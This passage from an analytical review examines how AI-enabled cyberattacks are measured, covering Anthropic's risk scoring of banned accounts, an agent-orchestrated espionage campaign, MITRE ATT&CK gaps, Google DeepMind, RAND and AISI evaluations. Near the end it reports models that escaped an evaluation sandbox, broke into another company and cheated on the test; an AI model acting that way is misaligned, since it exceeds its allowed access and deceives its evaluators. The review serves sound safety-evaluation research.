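Attackers mostly wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, almost 65% used it to disguise files or code, and about 55% sought help with disabling or getting around security tools. The last two are forms of defence evasion, a tactic that appeared in 84.4% of accounts.

Far fewer attackers used AI inside a network they had already broken into. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. These 54 had a mean risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique. The highest-risk actors were also three to five times as likely as the whole group to use AI for certain other work inside a network, such as extracting stored passwords. The highest-risk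 and lowest-risk actors used targeted phishing and other common techniques about equally often.

Guru and colleagues sorted the scores into low, medium, high and critical tiers. The share of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) presents this as consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, and links it to a shift towards later stages of attacks. Use of AI to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

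Those changes look too small to account for the whole rise. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and Guru and colleagues report that the most common techniques barely changed. The medium tier seems to begin near the middle of the range of scores, since a third of actors scored above its threshold in one half and just over 50% did in the other. Many accounts probably score close to that threshold, so a modest general increase in scores could move a large number of them above it. The change in the mean score between the two halves would be more informative than the change in the share above the threshold.

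The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the score was 0.27, which means it accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. It also had little to do with skill. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues remark that five years ago a range of 16 might have indicated a well-resourced, mature operation. But investigators then would have counted what attackers did to their victims, whereas the 16 includes things that people only asked Claude to help with.

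The choice of interface made no detectable difference to risk, which is a little surprising because the formula adds points for using the API and Claude Code. Perhaps the interface adds few points, or perhaps chat-only actors made up the difference in other parts of the formula. Also, 80% of the actors used Claude Code, which left relatively few non-users for comparison.

### The actor that scored 100

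Anthropic gave the maximum score to GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. That is nearly twice the median, but dozens of medium-risk actors had a similar profile and several low-risk actors used more than 30. An analyst who ranked the accounts by number of techniques would have had little reason to investigate GTG-1002 first.

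The group differed in how it connected the techniques. It linked Claude Code to freely available penetration-testing tools so the model could run them, examine the results and choose what to try next. Claude mapped the targets' systems, exploited a weakness, collected passwords and keys, and used them to reach further systems. People chose the overall direction and controlled the final removal of data. Someone who asked a chatbot 30 separate questions and carried out every step by hand could have the same technique count, but would work far more slowly and need more skill.

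Counts also depend on who does the mapping. MITRE's own entry for the campaign lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques instead of 30. Guru and colleagues name three techniques as examples of the group's hands-on work inside networks, but MITRE lists none of them. The introduction to MITRE's entry mentions lateral movement, but the list includes no lateral-movement technique, so an analyst using only the list would miss the strongest marker of high risk in Anthropic's data. MITRE relied on published accounts while Anthropic had the group's logs, and the two used different versions of the framework, so some disagreement was likely.

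The case is good evidence against counting techniques, but weaker evidence that orchestration, the linking of many steps through an AI agent, produced the score of 100. An actor can reach 100 only by getting full marks for threat, vulnerability and impact, and none of these three parts has a separate measure of autonomy. GTG-1002 was a suspected Chinese espionage group that had broken into government systems, which would probably have earned it many of the threat and impact points however it used AI. Because the scale stops at 100, a later group that ran a more autonomous attack could not score higher.

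### Autonomous activity in the MITRE framework

All 13,873 observations fitted somewhere in the MITRE framework, but Guru and colleagues argue that the framework had no place for the behaviour that made GTG-1002 dangerous. It gives each technique, such as scanning a network or using a stolen password, an ID number. Version 18 had no number for an AI agent that links such actions, decides in real time where to go next and acts without human approval. Two intrusions could therefore have identical entries even if a person ran one and an agent ran the other. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that span the existing tactics, and Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE.

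MITRE had already added some uses of AI to its framework in version 19, released on 28 April 2026, five weeks before the study. According to the security company SCYTHE, the new techniques included "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services", and the release also added an AI-orchestrated campaign. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, version 19 also split defence evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. Defence evasion was the largest category in the study, so that category was no longer in the current framework when the study was published. However, mapping every account to version 18 prevented changes in the framework from affecting the comparison between the two half-years.

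MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October describe version 20 of ATT&CK, which added more "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Among the new techniques, Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists direct and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds an AI system instructions that make it act against its owner's wishes. A Japanese news article, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), also mentions data theft by AI agents. Each of these entries names one kind of action, rather than an agent planning and running a whole sequence. MITRE's separate ATLAS framework does not fill this gap either, because it mainly covers attacks on AI systems. For example, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has used it to prepare exercises in which defenders practise against prompt injection of an organisation's chatbot.

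A number for orchestration would be easiest for AI companies to use, since they have the logs. Investigators at a victim's site often can't tell whether AI took part, so they might leave the new category blank in cases where it applied. The statistics would then understate how common autonomous attacks are.

### Weaknesses of the score

Guru and colleagues tested whether the most skilled actors are also the riskiest. Technical sophistication is part of the risk score, so some correlation was inevitable. To correct for this, they removed sophistication from the total and compared it with the remaining score, which gave a correlation of only 0.28. They then ranked all 832 actors with and without the sophistication grade. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, and the top six actors were in the same order in both.

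This is a good answer to the worry that Claude's grading determines who ranks highest, but it isn't evidence that the grades are accurate. Sophistication is one of four components in a part worth 35 points, and the two rankings share everything else, so they were likely to agree even if Claude had graded badly. Inaccurate grades would also tend to weaken the correlation between skill and the rest of the score, so the figure of 0.28 could mean that skill no longer matters much, as Anthropic believes, or that Claude can't judge it well from prompts. Guru and colleagues don't report a comparison with grades from human analysts, which would help decide between these explanations.

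The finding about lateral movement may contain another circularity. In one passage, Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement and some other techniques as carrying the highest "risk weight in our scoring". If the formula awards extra points for those techniques, actors who use them will score higher by construction, and the gap of almost ten points is weak evidence that they pose a greater risk. The phrase could instead describe a pattern they found in the finished scores. The test with sophistication removed doesn't settle this, because any such weights would remain in both rankings.

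The test also doesn't bear on the rise from 33% to 56%, because a ranking would stay the same if every score went up by ten points. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Investigators who learn to recognise serious operations will find more of them, and will probably document them more fully, even if attackers behave as before. Changes in Claude might also have raised scores. The vulnerability part measures what the model can enable, so if the models of early 2026 were more capable than those of spring 2025, the same request from the same person could earn more points. In that case, the risk would have increased even if attackers had not changed.

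Selecting only well-documented accounts probably also favours people who used Claude heavily or carelessly. An actor who asked a few questions and left, or who hid the purpose of the work, is less likely to be in the data. The results therefore describe these 832 accounts rather than AI-enabled attackers in general. They can't support the claim by Guru and colleagues that the number of such attackers is growing, because the share of risky accounts in a selected group can rise even if the total number of attackers doesn't.

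Guru and colleagues write about which actors get the most uplift from AI, but their study's most serious limitation is that it doesn't compare how the same actors perform with and without AI. Anthropic's September report also lacks this comparison. Even with the sophistication grade removed, a competent spy who uses Claude to save an afternoon's work could score higher than a beginner who couldn't have attacked anyone without it.

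These objections matter less if investigators use the score only to decide which accounts to examine first. A rough ranking is enough for that, and a high score for someone who turns out to be harmless wastes only some of an investigator's time. The scores alone are not enough to estimate how much AI has raised the danger from cyberattacks.

### Changes to Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic updated its classifiers and other automated detectors to catch the techniques associated with high scores. It is also developing ways to detect behaviour that the MITRE framework doesn't describe well, such as an agent carrying out many steps alone or choosing where to go next in a network. On its most capable models, new safeguards check requests as they arrive and block prohibited work, including developing ransomware and stealing data in bulk. Some riskier requests could come from either an attacker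 or a defender, and Anthropic sends these through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals continue their work.

Guru and colleagues don't report how much misuse these changes have prevented. The changes will also make the study harder to repeat. If the detectors now look for techniques associated with high scores, a larger share of the accounts they catch will have high scores, so the proportion at medium risk or above could rise again even if attackers' behavior doesn't change. To separate changes in detection from changes in attackers' behavior, Anthropic could run the old and new detectors on the same sample of accounts, or rescore accounts from both years with the same versions of Claude and the classifiers.

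## Choosing capability tests from records of real attacks

Anthropic used its records of banned accounts to judge misuse that had already happened. Evaluators can also use such records before a model's release to decide what to test. The choice of tests matters because security puzzles are plentiful and easy to score, but a model can do well on them without helping much with the part of an attack that real attackers find difficult.

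### From a decision to a dangerous level

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how to derive a test. An evaluator first identifies the decision the test will inform, then models the threat, works out which capability the attacker would need, and sets the level at which that capability becomes dangerous. Gekker and colleagues worked at Pattern Labs, which has supplied cybersecurity tests to Google DeepMind. Their advice comes from practice, and they leave experimental validation to future work.

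Gekker and colleagues use a running example in which a decision-maker must choose whether to allow the release of an AI system that might enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. They assume that experts will analyse the test results before the decision, and that the decision-maker cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction. These limits save work later. For instance, the evaluator doesn't need a scenario about attacking a nuclear plant if the jurisdiction has none.

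The evaluator then makes the threat model concrete with risk scenarios, which specify targets, timing and other circumstances. In one scenario from the paper, a talented developer uses a language model to write advanced ransomware and sells it to several criminals. In the running example, the decision-maker is concerned only with insiders, meaning developers who already work for the infrastructure operator.

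That restriction largely determines which capability to test. Insiders can already program and know something about their employer's systems, so AI help with either adds little. They also have less need to research the target from outside. Gekker and colleagues therefore choose to test the ability to move laterally through the network while still running malicious code. They generally advise evaluators to look for capabilities that remove a bottleneck, handle the hardest part of the work or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale.

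The threshold in the example is based on the reasoning that malicious code is unlikely to do much harm on a monitored network if basic security software would stop it. The dangerous level is therefore the ability to write code that spreads from inside the network and that standard security products are very unlikely to detect.

A threshold should be measurable and clearly connected to the threat, and experts looking at the results should be able to agree on whether the model has crossed it. Gekker and colleagues want any argument about the threshold to happen while the test is being designed. This seems wise, because once the results are in, knowing which interpretation would delay a release could bias the argument.

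Lateral movement is linked to high risk scores in Anthropic's records, which gives the example some support. But Gekker and colleagues based their choice on assumptions, and different assumptions would have produced a different test. If the decision-maker had worried about outsiders, for example, researching the target would have stayed on the list.

Even a well-chosen capability can be hard to test in isolation. Gekker and colleagues consider a test in which a model must discover a flaw in code. The model may instead reproduce the answer from its training data or, if it has internet access, look it up. Testers can cut off that access, but this makes the test less realistic because real attackers have the internet.

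### Threat scenarios and the distance to harm

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly recommends that AI companies start with the worst plausible outcomes, such as a destructive attack on infrastructure. Companies can identify these by studying past disasters, like the 2017 NotPetya malware outbreak, and by consulting specialists. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the guidance came out of discussions among member firms.

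Each outcome then needs a detailed scenario that specifies the threat actor, the weakness, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. A company can use the scenario to look for the stages where an attacker would need AI or gain a large advantage from it. The Forum suggests using data from real incidents for this, including reports by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm.

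The Forum also suggests linking each threat model to particular test results, but its example is weak. It says a company might relate the feasibility of a threat to the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairing ordinary software bugs. A model that repairs bugs well has some of the skills an attacker wants, but the score doesn't show which stage of which attack has become easier. Elsewhere, the guidance gives a more relevant list of five capabilities to check against the resources attackers already have: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day exploit, developing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system, and attacking a well-defended target autonomously.

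Most companies' danger thresholds concern either novices who get a lot of help or AI systems that attack on their own. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies generally have no threshold for skilled, well-funded groups, although such groups may be able to do the most harm. The suspected Russian spy group in Anthropic's September report used AI at every stage of its work. A company that based its tests only on thresholds for novices and autonomous attacks could easily overlook this kind of help.

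CSIS, a Washington think tank, uses the image of a ladder and a gate to account for differences between actors. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and the ladder is what the actor can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, equipment and access. Every actor starts with part of the ladder, and AI may add some of the missing rungs. For example, a model might explain uranium enrichment, but it can't supply centrifuges. The explanation would be of little use to an ordinary person but could help a state that has a civilian nuclear industry more. The gate's height represents only how difficult the harm is to achieve, not how severe it would be.

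CSIS wants evaluators to report six things:

- the harm, and the point at which it becomes feasible
- the actor, and what that actor already has
- the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human work and physical obstacles that remain
- any help the same capability gives to defenders

It compares this to the marginal-risk approach in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what an actor could do with existing tools.

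The ladder helps explain why a single score can't describe the danger to everyone, but it has no unit. An evaluator could use it to say that a novice remains further from the gate than an expert, but not how much closer a new model has brought either of them.

### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

Google DeepMind measures AI's effect on attackers' costs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of attack stages that have always been expensive. For instance, finding a zero-day flaw can take specialists months. If AI did most of that work, attackers who could never have afforded the search might be able to carry out attacks that use such flaws.

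Rodriguez and colleagues compare their approach to measuring inflation, in which statisticians track the price of a basket of goods that represents what people buy. They propose tracking what it costs attackers to carry out a basket of representative attacks, and updating the basket as attackers' habits change.

To fill it, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued from more than 20 countries, along with the group's wider collection of incidents. They gave priority to attacks that were both harmful and likely, and judged likelihood from the use of AI by known advanced persistent threats, a term for skilled and well-resourced groups that often work for states. They ended up with seven types of attack:

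- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, in which the attacker overwhelms a website or network with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker secretly intercepts communication between two parties
- SQL injection, in which the attacker slips database commands into a website's input
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, in which the attacker plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit

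The 12,000 records are of attempts, so, like Anthropic's, they are better evidence of what attackers wanted than of what worked. Relying on known groups may also give too little weight to ordinary criminals. The seven types overlap. Rodriguez and colleagues list Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, as a zero-day attack, but it was also malware. The overlap matters little for choosing varied tests, but it could make a true price index count the same work twice.

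### Finding the bottlenecks

Rodriguez and colleagues divided attacks into seven stages, following a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. They made a first list of bottlenecks using Mandiant's threat intelligence, which includes detailed reconstructions of real breaches. In phishing, one bottleneck was gathering information about the target. In denial-of-service attacks, one was generating enough traffic and getting it past the defences.

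They then checked the list with a form of expert elicitation. They chose 13 exceptionally damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, among them Stuxnet, NotPetya, the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. Ten offensive security specialists at Google estimated the working days and direct expenses that a hypothetical Google security expert of median skill, with no AI tools, would need to repeat each stage. Two specialists assessed each of seven attacks, and one assessed each of the other six. The specialists then commented on one another's figures, and those who had assessed the same attack could revise their own.

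Rodriguez and colleagues converted the working days into money and counted any stage that took at least 10% of the total as a bottleneck.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation | Builds or adapts the tools | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
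| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to get in | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised systems from outside | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data, causes damage or achieves another aim | 5 | 17.6% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be averages over all 13 attacks. The first two stages, both preparation, account for more than half of the estimated cost.

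The 10% rule is generous. If all seven stages cost the same, each would account for about 14% of the total, so a stage can count as a bottleneck even if it costs less than average. The sample is also so small that one attack can greatly change an average. Including SolarWinds raises the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000.

A larger uncertainty is whose effort these estimates describe. The specialists all worked for one company and imagined a skilled colleague, who could get through a difficult stage by spending more time on it. A beginner might get stuck at a stage that the colleague would finish in an afternoon, and extra days might not help. The estimates are therefore a better guide to how much time AI could save an expert than to what it would let a novice do. The specialists also knew how each attack had succeeded, whereas the original attackers had spent effort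 on dead ends too. Most of those dead ends probably came in the early stages, so preparation's true share of the effort could be even higher.

### From bottlenecks to tests and costs

For their tests, Rodriguez and colleagues took 50 challenges from a library that Pattern Labs keeps unpublished so that models can't have learned the solutions in training. Some require the model to find and exploit a weakness in a single system, and others require it to avoid detection or reach a goal in a simulated network. All are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model succeeds by finding a hidden piece of text called the flag.

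The format makes scoring easy but differs from a real attack. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, testers tell the model exactly what to look for, while an attacker has to work out what is worth pursuing. Simulated networks also often have no defenders. Results depend on the tools and instructions that testers give the model too, and companies have no common standard for these.

In the final step of the framework, evaluators would turn the results into a cost differential score, an estimate of how much a model changes the cost of an attack. Defenders could use the score to decide which stages to protect first. Security teams could imitate a known group, such as the Iranian espionage group APT42, adding AI where it would lower the cost most. Rodriguez and colleagues also propose judging a defence by how much of the attacker's cost it restores.

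It is difficult to estimate from test results how much a model would reduce attackers' costs. Solving 40% of the challenges in some area does not mean that a model cuts attackers' costs there by 40%. An evaluator would need to know how long people take on the same tasks, how much of the attack stage those tasks represent, what the model costs to run, and how much time an attacker would lose when it fails. Trials with human participants can measure some of this directly.

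The effect on the cost of a whole attack also depends on the stage's share of that cost. For example, if AI did half of the weaponisation work at no cost, the whole attack would become about 18% cheaper, based on the average figures in the table. Rodriguez and colleagues published a chart of potential cost reductions by attack type and stage, but they measured the rate at which a model solved challenges.

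### The trial with Gemini 2.0 Flash

Rodriguez and colleagues ran the tests on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced with far stronger models. The model could run up to 30 commands per challenge, one per turn. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both of the simplest, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 of medium difficulty and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often got the details of commands wrong, fell back on generic strategies or repeated small variations of something that had failed. The researchers concluded that it could neither carry out a complete attack nor help significantly with a serious one. They thought AI at the time could help attackers work faster and at larger scale but did not give them breakthrough capabilities.

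The introduction to the same paper gives a slightly different result of 12 solved challenges, 6 of them easy and none hard. The results may differ because the researchers ran the model with two sets of supporting software, one from Google and one from Pattern Labs. If so, the choice of software alone changed the share of easy challenges solved from 50% to 75%.

The results also varied by skill. The model succeeded in 40% of cases on operational security, which means staying hidden during and after an attack, 30% on malware development, 11.11% on reconnaissance and 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. These percentages match 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, which add up to 11 of 50. The exploitation figure therefore probably reflects one solved challenge, and solving one more would have doubled it. Even if the 16 challenges were a random sample of such tasks, 1 success in 16 would be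 compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 30%.

The gap between 40% and 6.25% may be too wide to be pure chance, but it could come from the design of the challenges. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better on operational security because those tasks relied less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. If the exploitation challenges were also harder on average, the comparison is even weaker evidence about the two skills.

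Still, they concluded that evaluators had paid too little attention to hiding an attack and keeping access to a compromised system. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), Google DeepMind's public summary, prominently features this finding. Anthropic's later account data are better evidence for it than the 15 or so challenges, because defence evasion was so common among the banned accounts.

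The cost estimates fit this conclusion less well. Rodriguez and colleagues connect the operational security results mainly with installation and with command and control. Those stages accounted for less than 10% of the average attack's cost, so automating them completely would save an attacker little. The conclusion may still be right, because an attacker who goes unnoticed is more likely to succeed and has more time to do damage. But a score based on the cost of attempting an attack would leave out most of that benefit.

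### Google's later tests

The tests became too easy within months. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) concentrates on the 12 hard challenges. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of them, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It solved two of the 11 using shortcuts the designers had not intended. Google counted both because its specialists thought that the model could probably have solved them properly and that the shortcuts made them only slightly easier.

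Some of the improvement since Gemini 2.0 Flash may come from more generous test conditions. Google let its later models search the web and gave them between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, counting one success as a solution. But with 11 of 12 challenges solved, the set could measure little further progress.

Google had expected this and developed 13 harder challenges with the same outside company. Each simulates a complete attack with several stages, and together they cover all seven types in the 2025 framework. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google decided that the model had reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks but not its critical capability level, the point at which a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

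Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0 out of 13 is good evidence that it could not carry out such attacks alone under Google's test conditions, but weaker evidence about uplift, which the critical level concerns. A model that fails at the last step gets the same zero as one that fails at the first, and a human attacker could take over wherever the model gets stuck. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in the same month, people directed the operation at important points and Claude did much of the work in between.

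As well as using the solve rate, Google went through each past attack with one or two specialists, estimated the cost of every stage and judged how much of it AI might foreseeably automate. This is close to the cost score that Rodriguez and colleagues proposed. Google used the estimates to interpret the test results, but published its conclusion as a decision about the threshold rather than as a percentage or a sum of money. Outsiders therefore can't check how large a cost reduction would have changed the decision.

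According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis of Google's own document, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. By October 2026, Google was instead promoting its models' cyber capabilities. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a vulnerability benchmark, and that Google released it first to vetted defenders. This score isn't directly comparable with the earlier 6.25% because the tests are different, but it suggests that work on vulnerabilities, where the 2025 model was weakest, has become a strength. Again, a single benchmark score of this kind doesn't show which attacks have become easier to carry out, or by how much.

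More realistic tests also need better containment. CSIS describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which models escaped from their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They exploited a previously unknown flaw, moved between systems and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The incident was better evidence of their ability than the test, since the systems they broke into were real. Because models can cheat, testers also have to check how a model solved the task before they trust a high score.

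### Updating the attack chains

Records of past attacks may be a poor guide to what attackers will do with better AI. The 13 attacks whose costs Google's specialists estimated took place between 2010 and 2023, when attackers had little or no help from language models. The specialists identified where human labour was expensive, and AI may well reduce those costs first. But cheap AI labour could also make it worthwhile to carry out attacks that nobody attempted before because they took too much work.

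The exploit_agent system, which turned security patches into exploits, is a possible example. It doesn't quite fit any of the seven types. It attacked flaws that the software's makers had already fixed but some users had not yet patched, so its attacks were not zero-day attacks. A tester could cover parts of the process with existing challenges and still miss the advantage of doing it quickly for many programs.

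Rodriguez and colleagues intended their basket of attacks to include expected future ones as well as common past ones. They promise to keep updating the attack chains, bottlenecks and tests as real misuse changes and new models appear. The Frontier Model Forum likewise tells companies to revise their threat models as they learn from incidents and threat intelligence.

Frequent revision makes results harder to compare over time. If a new model scores lower after the tests change, it may be less capable or the tests may be harder. Running the old and new tests side by side for a while helps. Google did this with Gemini 3 Pro, which passed 11 of 12 old tests and 0 of 13 new ones. The two results together were more informative than either would have been alone.

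That revision changed the challenges but kept the original seven types of attack. Google does not seem to have published a new list separately. It may have revised its scenarios in its safety reports on individual models, since the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on cyber threat models. Outside researchers would struggle to produce an equivalent update because Google holds both the catalogue of 12,000 attempts and Mandiant's detailed records of breaches.

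## Measuring how much AI helps attackers of different skill

Gemini worked alone in Google's tests, so the scores do not measure how much a particular attacker would gain from using it. That gain also depends on what the attacker can already do. If a model solves half of a set of challenges, an expert who can already solve the same half gains little except time. A novice may gain nothing because they do not know enough to tell a good answer from a bad one or to run the code.

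A randomised trial directly measures how much AI helps people. Researchers recruit people of known skill and randomly choose who gets the model. With enough people, the groups will be similar in talent, patience and experience, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI. Anthropic's case studies of real attackers had no comparison group. To find out whether novices gain more than experienced people, researchers have to compare the groups separately at each skill level, which leaves fewer people in each comparison.

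### RAND's trial

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned RAND to run a trial of this kind on lower-skilled attackers. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, whom they grouped by skill into novices and technical participants. Some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity. Half of all participants could use AI, and the other half were in control groups without it. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

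Participants attempted three attack chains, each a complete attack from start to finish. The challenges involved network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. But most of the estimated effects of AI on completing whole chains were not statistically significant.

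A rough calculation shows how uncertain such figures are. Suppose that half of the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and that 20% of those without AI finished the easiest chain. A gain of 18 points would then have a margin of error of about 20 points, so the true effect could be anything from slightly negative to almost 40 points. The 13-point difference between the tiers' gains, 18 and 5 points, would be even less certain, with a margin of error of about 30 points. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly say there is limited evidence that novices gain more.

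Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were also not statistically significant. Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, but the comparison includes only those who finished. If AI helped some weaker participants finish slowly who would otherwise have failed, their times would make the AI group look slower. The figures could therefore understate how much time AI saves people who would have succeeded without it.

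AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people basic skills, motivation or both, rather than an equal boost at every step. Any boost to motivation may matter less outside a trial, because a criminal who expects to make money may keep going without a chatbot's encouragement, while a volunteer who gets stuck early loses nothing by stopping.

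Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of that group had to follow up at least three times, which slowed them down. The trial therefore measured what people gain from commercial models with safeguards on. They might have gained more from a model that never refuses.

### What a null result can rule out

A statistically insignificant result does not show that there is no effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends following one up with an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would have to be to matter, then check whether the data rule out an effect that large. In the rough calculation for novices, the data would rule out an uplift of 50 points but not one of 30, so a company that considered 30 points dangerous could not cite this result as evidence of safety.

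Completion rates don't measure partial help, as with Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero, but the low rate on the harder chains still shows that the chatbots of 2025 rarely enabled people like these to carry out those attacks in the time they had. If none of the roughly 78 people with AI had finished a chain, the true success rate for similar people would probably be below 4%. But 4% of 5,000 would-be attackers is 200 people, and the trial was too small to distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 0.5%.

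The larger limitation is the age of the models. Participants in the original trial used models from August 2025 as chatbots and had eight hours. RAND later tried the same challenges with Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity, and stepped in only when a process froze.

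This second exercise had no participants and no control group, but that matters little for the harder chains, because the trial had already shown that people almost never finished them. Anyone able to install and run Claude Code could now apparently finish all three. In at least one run, however, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target system, which made its task easier than the participants' had been. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding in its own right, because a real attacker's agent might also exploit a system that its owner had only partly repaired after an earlier break-in.

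The change from chatbots to agents may matter as much as the change in models. A chatbot user has to understand each suggestion, carry it out and report what happened, while an agent does all of this itself. Many real attackers were already using agents during the trial. Most of the actors in Anthropic's study of banned accounts used Claude Code, which suggests the trial gave its participants a weaker tool than many attackers had.

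Agents may not help everyone equally, either. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition with 36 challenges. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and elite teams up to 4.1 times as many, but less-skilled teams did worse with AI. Aguirre and colleagues tentatively saw the opposite pattern. The competition was much larger than RAND's trial, but it was not randomised. Weak teams that expected to struggle may have been more likely to bring an AI agent, which would make agents appear to hurt performance.

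### AISI's tests on cyber ranges

AISI also tests models on their own in cyber ranges. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. A year later, two models had solved AISI's hardest range.

| Range | What it simulates | Complete solutions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts in April, 6 of 10 with a newer version in May; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
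| Cooling Tower | An attack on a network that includes industrial equipment | Claude Mythos Preview: none in April, 3 of 10 with the newer version in May |
| Zero Energy | An attack on the hardened network of a fictional research company | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step test. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed an average of 22 steps in April and finished the whole test 3 times. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. A person who could take over where Mythos Preview stopped would have had about ten steps left on average, which the number of complete solutions doesn't show.

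AISI also estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. It is unclear by how much, because Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt.

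The remedy was to build harder ranges. AISI built one, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range had no planted route to the goal, unlike earlier ones, so the models had to find their own. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the simulated company's research systems. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

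GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), so the missing success was not a failure by the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate of at least about 75% on this network. All the runs used the same network, though, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do on others.

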